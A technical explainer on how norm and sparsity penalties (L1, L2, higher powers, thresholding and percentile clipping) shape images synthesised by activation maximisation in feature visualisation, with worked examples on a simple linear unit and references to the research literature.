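# Sparsity penalties in feature visualisation: how penalising input norms changes the synthesised image

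## How an image is synthesised for a unit, and what goes wrong without a penalty

Feature visualisation uses example images to show what a part of a neural network responds to. The examples can be photographs from a collection, or a program can synthesise them by adjusting the pixels of an image until the chosen part of the network responds strongly. Synthesised images tend to look like noise to a person unless something restrains the search. Researchers have restrained it in various ways from the start, and one of the simplest is a penalty on the size of the pixel values. Some of these penalties produce a sparse image, in which most pixels stay blank and a few carry the pattern.

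An image network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. An activation function then turns the sum into the neuron's output, called its activation. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a weighted sum of 0.666. The activation function in this example, the rectifier or ReLU, keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has a sum of about −3.0 for the same inputs, so its activation is zero.

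Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and compute one number at each position. These numbers form a map called a channel. A visualisation can target a single position in a channel, the whole channel, the score for an output class such as "gorilla", or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. This section uses "unit" for any of these targets.

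When a search through a collection finds photographs that activate a unit, it is often unclear what in them causes the activation. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that if a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues similarly that synthesis separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany those causes in photographs. This argument holds only so far as the synthesised image contains causes that also operate in ordinary images.

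### Gradient ascent on pixels

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the usual method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and named it activation maximisation. It adjusts the network's input and leaves the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights.

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, worked with images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, which makes 154,587 numbers. The search begins with some starting image x, often random noise. The network processes it, and the chosen unit takes on some activation a(x). Backpropagation, the same procedure that serves for training, then runs backwards through the layers and yields the gradient: for every number in the image, the rate at which the activation would change if that number rose slightly. The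 program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. Each step raises values with a positive gradient and lowers those with a negative one, and the values with the largest gradients move furthest. The altered image goes through the network again to give a new gradient, and the loop repeats for a set number of steps or until the activation nearly stops growing.

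The result is a local maximum, meaning that no small change to the image would raise the activation further, but a very different image might produce a higher one. Erhan and colleagues ran each search from nine random starting images to see how much this matters. For 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. For 20 by 20 pixel patches, the results no longer agreed, and they doubted that a single simple picture could represent a unit for larger images.

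Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier with 1,000 classes, trained on 1.2 million photographs. They maximised the raw score of a class rather than its probability, because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the others fall. Maximising the probability gave them poorer images. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" output as well, so it may not show what is distinctive about the unit.

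### Penalty, constraint and operator

Restraining the size of the pixel values requires a measure of size. The usual one is the Lp norm:

‖x‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The sum runs over all the numbers in the image, and bᵢ is the baseline, the value that counts as zero at that place. With p = 1 the norm is the total distance of the pixels from the baseline, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. The value of p determines how much a few large values count relative to many small ones. An image with one value 10 away from the baseline has the same L1 norm as an image with ten values 1 away, but their L2 norms are 10 and about 3.2.

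The baseline is easy to overlook because most implementations set it when preparing the data. Yosinski and colleagues subtract the average training image from every input, so a zero means "the same as the average image at this spot". Simonyan and colleagues start from an image of zeros in this sense and add the average image back at the end. A pixel that never changes therefore comes out in the average colour, typically greyish, rather than black. A penalty on the norm pulls pixels towards that colour.

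The most common way to apply the norm is as a penalty. The search then maximises not the activation alone but

a(x) − R(x)

where R(x) grows with whatever is unwanted in the image. Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = λ‖x‖₂², the squared L2 norm times a constant λ. The constant works as an exchange rate: a change to the image is worth making only if it gains more activation than it costs in size. In each step the program adds the gradient of the activation and subtracts the gradient of the penalty.

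Erhan and colleagues had used a constraint instead. They looked for the image with the highest activation among all images of a fixed norm ρ, rescaling the image after every step to the average norm of the examples in the dataset. A unit in the first layer needs some such bound because its weighted sum doubles whenever every value of the image doubles, so an unbounded search would never end. With the norm fixed, the image that activates such a unit most is a scaled copy of the unit's own weights. But the constraint still lets one pixel move very far from the baseline as long as others stay close to it. Erhan and colleagues also tried keeping every pixel between 0 and 1 on the digits, but found the results worse and argued that a picture of what a unit detects need not be a valid input image.

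An operator is the most flexible of the three devices. After each gradient step, the program replaces the image with a slightly more regular version of itself:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

The operator r may multiply every value by a number just below 1, blur the image, or set some pixels to the baseline. The first is close to an L2 penalty, since the gradient of λ‖x‖₂² is 2λx, and subtracting a small multiple of x shrinks every value by the same fraction. But Yosinski and colleagues, who proposed the operator form, point out that it also allows operations that are not the gradient of any penalty. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of the update, the operator acts on the old image before the program adds the gradient, so a pixel just set to the baseline moves off it again within the same update.

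### Three ways for an unrestrained search to fail

Without any restraint, the search can maximise a unit's output without producing a recognisable image. Nguyen and colleagues start from random noise and maximise the "bell pepper" output of a well-known classifier. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured noise. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) attributes the general problem to training, which leaves such a network essentially "unspecified" outside the domain of natural images. A search over all possible pixel values spends most of its time outside that domain. The resulting images have several distinct faults, which call for different remedies.

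Extreme pixel values are the simplest case. The update rule does not keep pixels within the range that a camera can record or a screen can show, and where the gradient keeps the same sign, each step pushes the value further out. A few such pixels can then dominate the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, met this problem in a related task, reconstructing an image from the activations it had caused. They added a penalty with p = 6 so that the values would stay in a target interval "instead of diverging". The same problem occurs in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026), which searches the compressed code from which an image generator produces its pictures, rather than changing pixels directly. Most values in that code normally lie between −3 and 3, and values outside this range give oversaturated, overexposed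 pictures. To prevent this, the paper adds a penalty that is zero inside the range and grows with the square of the excess beyond it.

High-frequency patterns are textures that change from one pixel to the next, such as speckle or a fine checkerboard, and they can activate a unit strongly even at moderate pixel values. According to Olah and colleagues, carefully tuning the step size does not remove them. A long enough run usually brings out something of what the unit actually detects, but the fine patterns still dominate. The researchers see a close relation between these patterns and adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

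Newer networks still have this problem. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) describes the same high-frequency artifacts, and a lack of consistent global structure, when the search has no restraint. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call high-frequency noise the central failure of the method. When they did not start from a plausible-looking image, the images for every unit they tested degenerated into noise. Even with their full set of restraints, one channel's images degenerated into noise at two of the three stages they examined, although its activation reached 11.7, against a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5. A high activation is therefore poor evidence that an image shows anything useful.

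The remaining failure is less obvious but matters most for sparsity. Yosinski and colleagues observed that after they suppressed extreme values and high frequencies, the image still contained non-zero values everywhere. Some pixels showed the object the unit responds to. The gradient at nearly all the other pixels was small but not zero, so their values also changed and filled the background with weak patterns.

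A rough calculation shows why the search keeps adding weak patterns to the background. For a small step, each value raises the activation by the step size times the square of its gradient. If 1,500 values belong to the object and have a gradient of 1, while 150,000 belong to the background and have a gradient of 0.1, each background value contributes a hundredth as much as an object value. But there are a hundred times as many background values, so the background adds as much activation as the object. Although the weak patterns contribute to the activation, they are a nuisance because a viewer cannot easily tell them from the part that matters.

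### Where the high frequencies come from

One explanation is the way convolutional networks reduce the size of an image. A strided convolution moves its filter two pixels at a time instead of one. If the filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel falls under two neighbouring filter positions and the pixels in between fall under only one. The backward pass follows the same connections, so every second pixel collects contributions from twice as many places. In two dimensions the factor becomes four, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, and the gradient takes on a checkerboard pattern. Some pixels then receive much larger steps than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the image's content.

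Pooling has a similar effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position and none to the rest of the window. Odena and colleagues believed this causes a second, less orderly kind of fine noise. Olah and colleagues say strided convolutions and pooling are an important part of the cause, but that they do not fully understand the patterns.

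Yosinski and colleagues had earlier proposed an explanation based on the network's weights. The first layer of their network contains filters for coarse and fine edges. Photographs hold more energy in coarse structure, so the coarse filters respond more strongly. The five filters with the lowest frequencies had a mean activation of 90, about 17 times the mean of 5.4 for the five with the highest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may need larger weights on the fine filters to make up for their weak signals. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so it would then pass more gradient to fine detail than to coarse. This is a hypothesis, since the measurement covers activations rather than weights, and Yosinski and colleagues themselves call it "only one tentative explanation".

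Later evidence favours the network's layout as the source of high frequencies in the gradient. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gradient's power lies in high frequencies at each layer of two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The high-frequency share jumped at each max-pooling step. It fell when they replaced max pooling with average pooling, and in VGG16 it also fell when they reduced the stride to 1. An untrained ResNet50 had much the same profile as the trained one, so the effect doesn't require learnt weights, although they might add to it in other networks. Muzellec and colleagues were studying maps of which pixels matter in a given photograph, not synthesised images, but both rely on the same gradient. They also suspect that transformers, which lack these pooling steps, behave differently.

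A norm penalty cannot deal with all of this. The Lp norm depends on the pixels' values but does not depend on their arrangement. Over a uniform baseline, rearranging the pixels of a smooth disc into fine speckle would leave the norm unchanged. A norm penalty can therefore limit extreme values but leave a faint high-frequency pattern in place, which is why many methods add a separate smoothness penalty. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing what a network has learnt, still combines the two, using a squared L2 norm to penalise large pixel values and a second term to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Whether the norm penalty also clears the background depends on p.

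## What each norm does to the image, worked out for a simple unit

The effect of p is easiest to work out for a linear unit, whose activation is a plain weighted sum of the pixels:

a(x) = w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signed difference between pixel i and the baseline, and wᵢ is the pixel's weight. The unit's gradient is w for every image. Simonyan and colleagues start from the same linear model to explain how to rank pixels by importance, because the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. An image of four grey pixels with weights 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 is enough to show how the norms differ.

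### A fixed norm

Suppose first that the search may choose any image whose Lp norm equals a fixed budget ρ. Each xᵢ should have the same sign as its weight, since the opposite sign would lower the activation and leave the norm unchanged. That leaves the sizes. At the best image, shifting a little of the budget from one pixel to another cannot raise the activation, so the ratio of gain to cost must be the same for every pixel. Moving pixel i slightly further from the baseline gains |wᵢ| per unit of distance. The cost is the rate at which |xᵢ|ᵖ grows, which is p|xᵢ|^(p−1). With μ as the common ratio, |wᵢ| = μp|xᵢ|^(p−1), and for p above 1 this gives

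xᵢ ∝ sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1))

The exponent 1/(p−1) determines how strongly the image exaggerates or flattens the differences between the weights. The results for the four-pixel unit are as follows.

| Fixed norm | Exponent 1/(p−1) | The four pixels, scaled so that the third is 1 | Activation from the first pixel | Activation from the fourth pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | undefined | everything on the first pixel | 100% | 0% |
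| L1.5 | 2 | 16 : 4 : 1 : 0.25 | 88% | 0.2% |
| L2 | 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 : 0.5 | 75% | 1.2% |
| L6 | 0.2 | 1.32 : 1.15 : 1 : 0.87 | 59% | 4.8% |
| L∞ | 0 | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 53% | 6.7% |

With the L2 norm, the image is a scaled copy of the weights, as it was under Erhan and colleagues' constraint. Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016) point out in *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* that this still holds when an increasing activation function follows the weighted sum, because raising the sum also raises the output. The L∞ norm is the limit for very large p and equals the largest distance of any pixel from the baseline. Once one pixel has reached that distance, the others can move just as far without increasing the norm, so every pixel ends up at that distance from the baseline.

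The formula is undefined at p = 1 because its exponent would require dividing by zero. At p = 1, each further unit of change to a pixel adds the same amount to the norm, however far the pixel has already moved. A unit of budget therefore always adds 4 to the activation if used on the first pixel and 2 if used on the second. The whole budget goes to the first pixel, and it would even if the second had a weight of 3.9. If two pixels shared the largest weight, any split between them would be equally good.

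Only L1 leaves pixels exactly blank, because of how much penalty the first small step away from the baseline adds. For p above 1, the penalty's slope, p|xᵢ|^(p−1), is zero at xᵢ = 0, so the first step adds almost no penalty and any pixel with a non-zero weight moves off the baseline. For p = 1, the first step adds as much penalty as any other. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) explains this geometrically. For two pixels, the images with an L2 norm of at most ρ form a round disc, which is the same in every direction. The images with an L1 norm of at most ρ form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one of the two pixels is zero. A search that pushes outwards tends to end in a corner. According to *Nonsmoothness in Machine Learning* (2020), a penalty that sums the powers |xᵢ|ᵖ induces sparsity for any p from 0 to 1.

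L1.5 is a borderline case. It blanks no pixels, but in the example it reduces the fourth pixel to a sixty-fourth of the first. If the first pixel is 128 grey levels from the baseline, the fourth is only 2, which hardly anyone would notice. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, counts a solution as simple if most of its entries are "zero or negligible", and by that looser standard an L1.5 image can pass as sparse. In the earlier example, the background pixels had a tenth of the gradient of the object pixels, so L1.5 would give them a hundredth of the object's contrast, L2 a tenth, and L6 about 63%.

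### Limits on each pixel

Real images also limit each pixel's value, which makes the L1 result much less extreme. Suppose that no pixel may move more than 1 from the baseline and the L1 budget is 3. The first pixel can use only 1, so the rest of the budget goes to the pixels with the next largest weights. The best image is (1, 1, 1, 0), with an activation of 7. Solving without the limits and cutting the values back afterwards would turn (3, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), leaving two thirds of the budget unused and reaching an activation of only 4.

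In *Mind the box*, Croce and Hein (2021) worked this out for adversarial examples, where the baseline is a given photograph and the L1 budget limits the change to it. They show that the best step direction changes k pixel values instead of one. The number k depends on both the gradient and the current image, because a value already close to its limit can use little of the budget.

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for p above 1, each pixel follows the power rule until it reaches its limit and then stays there. The paper finds the common constant μ by sorting the pixels by the point at which each would reach its limit. In the four-pixel example, an L1.5 budget of about 1.66 and a limit of 1 give (1, 1, 0.25, 0.06). The limit makes the two strongest pixels equal, when their ratio would otherwise have been 4 to 1.

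### A penalty instead of a constraint

A penalty does not fix the size of the image in advance, and for a linear unit this makes a large difference. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, the search maximises

Σᵢ (wᵢxᵢ − λ|xᵢ|)

Each pixel can now be treated separately. Moving its value by 1 in the direction of its weight raises the activation by |wᵢ| and the penalty by λ, however far it has already moved. If |wᵢ| is below λ, the best value is zero. If |wᵢ| is above λ, moving further always increases the objective, so there is no best value. With λ = 5, the four-pixel image is blank. With λ = 1.5, the third and fourth pixels stay at zero while the first two grow without bound.

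The same thing happens with any norm, because doubling the image doubles both the activation and the penalty. Bach and colleagues use the dual norm to determine which outcome occurs. For a linear unit, this is the highest activation that an image of norm 1 can produce. If the dual norm of w is at most λ, the best image is blank, and otherwise the objective has no maximum. The dual norm is the largest weight, 4, for the L1 norm and the Euclidean length of w, about 4.61, for the L2 norm. The unsquared penalty λ‖x‖₂ therefore also gives either a blank image or an unbounded one.

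This is consistent with a standard result, which Bach and colleagues also state. For convex problems, where every local optimum is a global one, penalties and constraints are essentially equivalent, in that any solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one for some λ. In the example, that λ is exactly 4, whatever the budget. Every image of the form (t, 0, 0, 0), with t zero or positive, then scores zero, so λ cannot be used to choose the size of the image.

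Limiting every pixel to between −B and B restores a definite answer. Pixels with |wᵢ| above λ go to the limit, and those below λ stay at zero. With λ = 1.5 the result is (B, B, 0, 0), and with λ = 0.75 it is (B, B, B, 0). The image is sparse but has no gradation, so weights of 4 and 2 produce the same pixel value.

A squared L2 penalty works quite differently. For each pixel the search maximises wᵢxᵢ − λxᵢ². The slope of this expression, wᵢ − 2λxᵢ, is zero at

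xᵢ = wᵢ/(2λ)

Every pixel shrinks in the same proportion and none becomes blank. With λ = 0.5 the image is (4, 2, 1, 0.5), and with λ = 5 it is (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05). If a program stretches the contrast before displaying the image, as many do, the two images look identical.

Higher powers also give a finite image. A penalty of λΣ|xᵢ|ᵖ gives the same pixel proportions as a fixed Lp norm, so the table also applies here. Higher powers make the image less sensitive to λ. Doubling λ halves every pixel under a squared L2 penalty but reduces it by only 13% when the power is 6. Likewise, a unit with weights ten times as large produces an image ten times as strong with power 2 but only about 1.6 times as strong with power 6. High powers are therefore useful for keeping very different units within a similar range of pixel values.

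### Curvature and soft thresholding

An L1 penalty gives a graded image only if something makes further movement less worthwhile as the pixel moves away from the baseline. The simplest way to represent this is a quadratic term with curvature c, so that for each pixel the search maximises

wᵢxᵢ − (c/2)xᵢ² − λ|xᵢ|

The quadratic term may stand for a unit whose response levels off, or for a squared L2 penalty used together with the L1 penalty. The solution requires three cases. If xᵢ is positive, the slope is wᵢ − cxᵢ − λ, which is zero at xᵢ = (wᵢ − λ)/c. This value is positive only if wᵢ exceeds λ. If xᵢ is negative, the penalty slopes the other way and the solution is xᵢ = (wᵢ + λ)/c, which requires wᵢ to be below −λ. For weights between −λ and λ, any movement away from zero lowers the total, so the pixel stays at the baseline. Together, these cases give

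xᵢ = sign(wᵢ) · max(|wᵢ| − λ, 0)/c

This rule is soft thresholding: it moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero those that would cross it. With c = 1, the four-pixel image changes as λ rises:

- λ = 0 gives (4, 2, 1, 0.5).
- λ = 0.75 gives (3.25, 1.25, 0.25, 0).
- λ = 1.5 gives (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0).
- λ = 3 gives (1, 0, 0, 0).

The penalty blanks the weakest pixels first, but it also increases the relative differences among the remaining ones. The ratio of the first pixel to the second is 2 to 1 without the penalty, 2.6 to 1 with λ = 0.75 and 5 to 1 with λ = 1.5. Pixels just above the threshold become faint, so the result is not simply the original pattern with its background removed. *Structured Sparsity Promoting Functions* (2018) shows that this holds in general for convex penalties that promote sparsity, because the corresponding operation shrinks all inputs towards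 zero and sets those below a threshold to zero.

A penalty on the number of non-zero pixels avoids the shrinkage. If the penalty is λ for each non-zero pixel, regardless of its value, a pixel either stays blank or takes its unpenalised value wᵢ/c, which gains wᵢ²/(2c). The pixel is kept if that gain exceeds λ, a rule called hard thresholding. With c = 1 and λ = 1.5, the image is (4, 2, 0, 0), whereas the L1 penalty gave (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0). However, this penalty is not convex, and Bach and colleagues note that for many problems it leads to a hard combinatorial search over which entries to keep. The L1 norm is the usual convex substitute.

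### Three colours in one pixel

Each pixel in a colour image has three values, and a plain L1 norm penalises each one separately. Take a pixel whose red, green and blue weights are 2, 1 and 0.5. With λ = 1 and c = 1, soft thresholding leaves (1, 0, 0), so a pixel that mixed all three colours now differs from the baseline only in red. A second pixel with weights of 0.7 in all three colours returns to the baseline, because none of its weights reaches the threshold.

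A grouped norm penalises each pixel's three colour values together. It adds up the Euclidean lengths of the pixels' colour vectors, √(r² + g² + b²), so it acts as an L1 norm between pixels and an L2 norm within each pixel. For a given length, the colour vector that raises the activation most points in the same direction as the pixel's three weights. Only the length remains to be chosen, and soft thresholding applies to it as it did to a grey pixel. *Adaptive Three Operator Splitting* (2018) gives the resulting rule, which sets all three values to zero if the vector's length is at most λ and otherwise multiplies them by 1 − λ/length.

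The first pixel's weight vector has a length of about 2.29, so the factor is 0.56 and the pixel becomes (1.13, 0.56, 0.28). It is weaker, but its colours keep the same proportions. The grey pixel's weight vector has a length of 1.21, so it also stays nonzero, at 0.12 in each colour. Separate penalties therefore tend to keep pixels that depend strongly on one colour and remove those that depend moderately on all three. This is an artefact of how the program stores colour.

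Colour bias can arise without sparsity. In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi summed their penalty separately over the three colours. With the power 6, weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 would become roughly 1.15, 1 and 0.87, close to grey. In 2016, they replaced this with a penalty on the length of each pixel's colour vector, because the earlier version "might slightly bias the reconstruction of colors". Grouping the colours in this way is a separate choice from sparsity. The grouped version still raises each pixel's length to the sixth power, so it keeps a pixel's colours together but does not blank weak pixels.

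### Where the early penalties belong

Simonyan and colleagues' squared L2 penalty lies in the middle of the scale. It shrinks every pixel by the same fraction. Because their search starts from zeros, the image for a linear unit would remain a multiple of w, with the same pattern but weaker. If the search starts from random noise, the shrinkage also gradually removes that noise, which would otherwise stay in the image.

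Nguyen and colleagues describe this kind of shrinkage as a Gaussian prior, an assumption, made before considering the unit, that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average training image. Under this prior, large deviations are improbable, small ones are normal, and a value is almost never exactly zero. This agrees with the derivation, in which an L2 penalty discourages strong pixels but allows a faint pattern across the whole background.

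Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty is much closer to the L∞ end, because it was meant to keep pixels in range. The 2016 version divides the length of each pixel's colour vector by a typical length of 80, raises the result to the sixth power and averages over the image. Before averaging, a pixel of length 80 contributes 1 to the sum, one of length 160 contributes 64, one of length 40 about 0.016, and one of length 8 one millionth. The sixth power therefore puts almost no penalty on weak background pixels, whereas with a power of 1 the pixel at 8 would contribute a tenth as much as the one at 80.

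They combined this penalty with a hard limit of 160, beyond which the penalty is infinite. They observed that pixels tended to saturate without the softer term. The same happens with the linear unit when the only restriction is a limit on each pixel, because every pixel with a non-zero weight goes to the limit. The sixth-power term also penalises large values below the limit, so pixels can settle before reaching it.

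In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the penalty's multiplier with the same aim, setting it so that the penalty would be about 1 if most pixels had the largest value expected in a natural image, which they put at 128 for most networks. They also scaled their other term, the mismatch between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the original image, to lie roughly between 0 and 1. The 2016 paper adds that activation maximisation needs a bound most in networks without normalisation layers, because those layers cancel changes in the overall scale of the image.

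Penalising a norm therefore does not necessarily make an image sparse. All the penalties in this group reduce the image's magnitude, but none of them blanks a pixel that has any influence on a linear unit. An image can have a small L2 norm with every pixel slightly off the baseline, and a sparse image can have a large L2 norm if its few active pixels are strong enough. A description of a method that mentions only "norm regularisation" does not specify whether to expect reduced magnitude or sparsity.

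### What carries over to a deep network

The gradient of a deep network changes with the image, so the results for a linear unit apply only near a particular image x₀. Simonyan and colleagues use the standard linear approximation

a(x) ≈ a(x₀) + g·(x − x₀)

where g is the gradient at x₀. For small changes, g takes the place of the weights. The power rule then gives the best small step for a fixed Lp budget, with the current gradient in place of w. It does not give the best final image, because the next step starts from a different gradient. Paria and colleagues likewise note that a closed formula for the best image is difficult to obtain beyond the first hidden layer.

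Boreiko and colleagues use this local version, with a photograph as the baseline. They look for small changes to the photograph that make a classifier assign it to another class. For L1.5, each iteration of their method computes the gradient, solves the linear problem with the norm budget and pixel limits described above, and moves the image part of the way towards the solution. After 75 iterations, the result is a mixture of many such solutions, each for a slightly different gradient.

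Their comparison of norms suggests that the differences found for the linear unit also appear in a deep network. With L1, single pixels turned extreme, unnatural colours. With L2, the changes spread over the whole photograph, including the background. In one example, which turns a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the average distance of the changes from the dog was 0.04 pixels for L1, 2.85 for L1.5 and 77.82 for L2. They also measured how much the changed area overlapped with the object in 2,048 photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. L1 scored 0.05, because it changed so little of the object, while L1.5 scored 0.38 and L2 0.35. L1.5 has only a small advantage over L2 on this measure, but viewers in a separate study also found its changes subtler. The three norms necessarily had different budgets, so the choice of budget may explain part of the differences.

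When a synthesised image reaches a local maximum, the gradient of the activation must balance that of the penalty, as it does for the simple unit. With a squared L2 penalty this means that xᵢ = gᵢ/(2λ), so the finished image is a scaled copy of the activation's gradient at that image. With an L1 penalty, every non-blank pixel inside its limits has a gradient of exactly λ or −λ, and every blank pixel has a gradient between these values. A small change to a blank pixel would therefore not raise the activation enough to offset the added penalty, given the rest of the image, though the same pixel may matter a great deal in another image.

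Other conclusions do not carry over to deep networks. A stronger L2 penalty can change the pattern as well as its contrast, since the gradient at a faint image may differ from that at a strong one. Raising λ under an L1 penalty need not remove pixels one after another, because blanking some changes the gradients of the rest. The smooth gradation of soft thresholding is not guaranteed either. A network built only from weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling is linear within any region of image space where the same neurons remain active and the same positions supply the maxima. The activation has no curvature there, so a pixel with a gradient above λ keeps changing until it hits a limit or the image enters another region.

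An L1 penalty can prevent the search from starting. For example, a unit with the activation x₁x₂ responds only to two pixels together. At the blank image, the activation's gradient is zero for both pixels, so an L1 penalty of any strength makes that image a local maximum. If both pixels move to t, the score is t² − 2λt, which is positive once t exceeds 2λ. With λ = 1, the score is −1 at t = 1 and 3 at t = 3, so the search would have to pass through lower scores to reach better images. A squared L2 penalty creates no such barrier if λ is below 0.5, and a small disturbance that moves both pixels in the same direction is then enough to start the search.

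## How the penalty is applied: L1 terms, thresholds and clipping

A program can make a synthesised image sparse either by subtracting an L1 term from the activation before it computes the gradient, or by setting weak pixels to the baseline after each gradient step.

### An L1 term in the objective

Lucid, a TensorFlow library for feature visualisation, includes a notebook that reproduces some of the images from Olah and colleagues' 2017 article. One example combines an L1 term with two terms that favour smoothness. It starts with a trained classifier called InceptionV1, one channel in a middle layer, and a random 64 by 64 pixel image with colour values between 0 and 1. Each step then proceeds as follows.

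1. The network processes the image, and the program averages the channel's activation over all its positions.
2. The program adds up the distances of all 12,288 colour values from 0.5, which is mid-grey, and subtracts 0.05 times the sum.
3. It subtracts 0.25 times the total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a blur term with weight 1 that pulls the image towards a blurred copy of itself.
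4. It computes the gradient of this total with respect to the image and takes a step uphill.

The loop runs for up to 2,048 steps and outputs the final image. The example uses no jitter or other random transformation. It targets the channel's value before the ReLU. If it targeted the value after the ReLU, a channel that was inactive at the start would have no gradient, and the penalties alone would pull the image towards grey.

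Leaving the smoothness terms aside, a colour value moves away from grey only where the activation's gradient exceeds 0.05.

Plain gradient steps rarely bring a value exactly to the baseline, because the gradient of the L1 term changes sign abruptly there. For example, the weakest pixel of the linear unit in the previous section has a weight of 0.5. With a penalty of λ = 0.75, that pixel should be blank, since its weight is below λ. Above the baseline, the slope is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so with a step size of 0.1 each step lowers the pixel by 0.025. Below the baseline, the slope is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so a step raises it by 0.125. A pixel at 0.02 therefore moves to −0.005, then to 0.12, 0.095, 0.07, 0.045 and back to 0.02, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

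Soft thresholding avoids the problem. The program first takes a gradient step on the activation alone, which moves the pixel from 0.02 to 0.07. It then moves the value towards zero by the step size times λ, which is 0.075, and stops at zero rather than crossing it. At the next step the pixel rises to 0.05 and returns to zero, so it stays blank.

Pixel values hover closer to blank when the steps are smaller, but many programs use optimisers that adjust the step size for each value. RMSprop, for example, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weak L1 penalty can still produce steps of ordinary length wherever the activation's gradient is close to zero. This helps to clear the background, but it also means that lowering λ may not necessarily bring the values closer to blank. A deviation of one or two grey levels is invisible on a screen unless the program stretches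 the contrast, but it makes a count of exactly blank pixels meaningless.

### Clipping pixels with small norm

Yosinski and colleagues produced blank areas without an L1 term. They wanted to show only the main object and let other regions be exactly zero, a value that corresponds to the average training image in their network. One of their operators takes as input the image after a gradient step and a percentile chosen in advance.

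1. For each pixel, it computes the norm of the red, green and blue values together.
2. It finds the threshold below which the chosen percentage of these norms lies.
3. It sets all three colours to zero in every pixel below the threshold.

The remaining pixels keep their values, so this is hard thresholding applied to each pixel's colour channels as a group. Yosinski and colleagues selected four settings from a random search, and two of them use this operator, one at the 50th percentile and the other at the 20th. The image has 51,529 pixels, so the first setting blanks about 25,800 at every gradient step and the second about 10,300.

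A percentile is easier to set than λ because it does not depend on the scale of the activation. If every pixel value doubles, the threshold doubles too and the operator blanks the same pixels. But a percentile also fixes the share of pixels that are blanked. At the 50th percentile, the operator blanks half the image whether the unit responds to a texture that fills the frame or to a small spot. With an L1 penalty, this share depends on the unit's gradient.

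The operator also favours pixels that were strong early in the search. Suppose a blank pixel moves 0.2 away from the baseline in one step, while the weakest surviving pixels have reached 3 over many steps. The blank pixel falls below the threshold and is reset to zero, at this step and every later one. Without the resets, it would have reached 3 after 15 steps. If the search starts from strong random noise, the noise partly determines which pixels survive early on. Blurring gives blank pixels another way to recover, because it spreads colour into them from surviving neighbours. The setting with the 50th percentile includes a slight blur every fourth step, but the one with the 20th has none.

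### Clipping pixels with small contribution

A pixel can be far from the baseline and still hardly affect the unit. Yosinski and colleagues therefore designed a second operator that ranks pixels by how much the activation would change if the pixel were zero:

|a(x) − a(x₋ⱼ)|

Here x₋ⱼ is the image with pixel j set to zero. Computing this directly takes one forward pass for every pixel, or 51,529 passes at each step. A search of 200 steps would need more than ten million passes.

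One forward and backward pass gives the gradient, from which we can estimate how much the activation would change if each pixel were set to zero. Zeroing pixel j changes each of its colour values by −xⱼ꜀, where c is the colour. By the linear approximation from the previous section, the activation then changes by about −Σ꜀ xⱼ꜀gⱼ꜀, where gⱼ꜀ is the gradient with respect to xⱼ꜀. The complete operator takes the image, its gradient and a percentile.

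1. It multiplies each colour value by its gradient.
2. It adds the three products for each pixel and takes the absolute value of the sum.
3. It sets to zero every pixel whose result lies below the chosen percentile.

The output image again has a fixed share of blank pixels. The setting that uses this operator has a percentile of 90, which leaves only about 5,200 pixels non-blank.

Clipping by norm and clipping by contribution can rank the same pixels in opposite orders. A pixel with a norm of 40 and a gradient of 0.01 in the same direction contributes 0.4, while one with a norm of 5 and a gradient of 0.2 contributes 1. Clipping by norm would remove the second pixel first, even though it contributes more.

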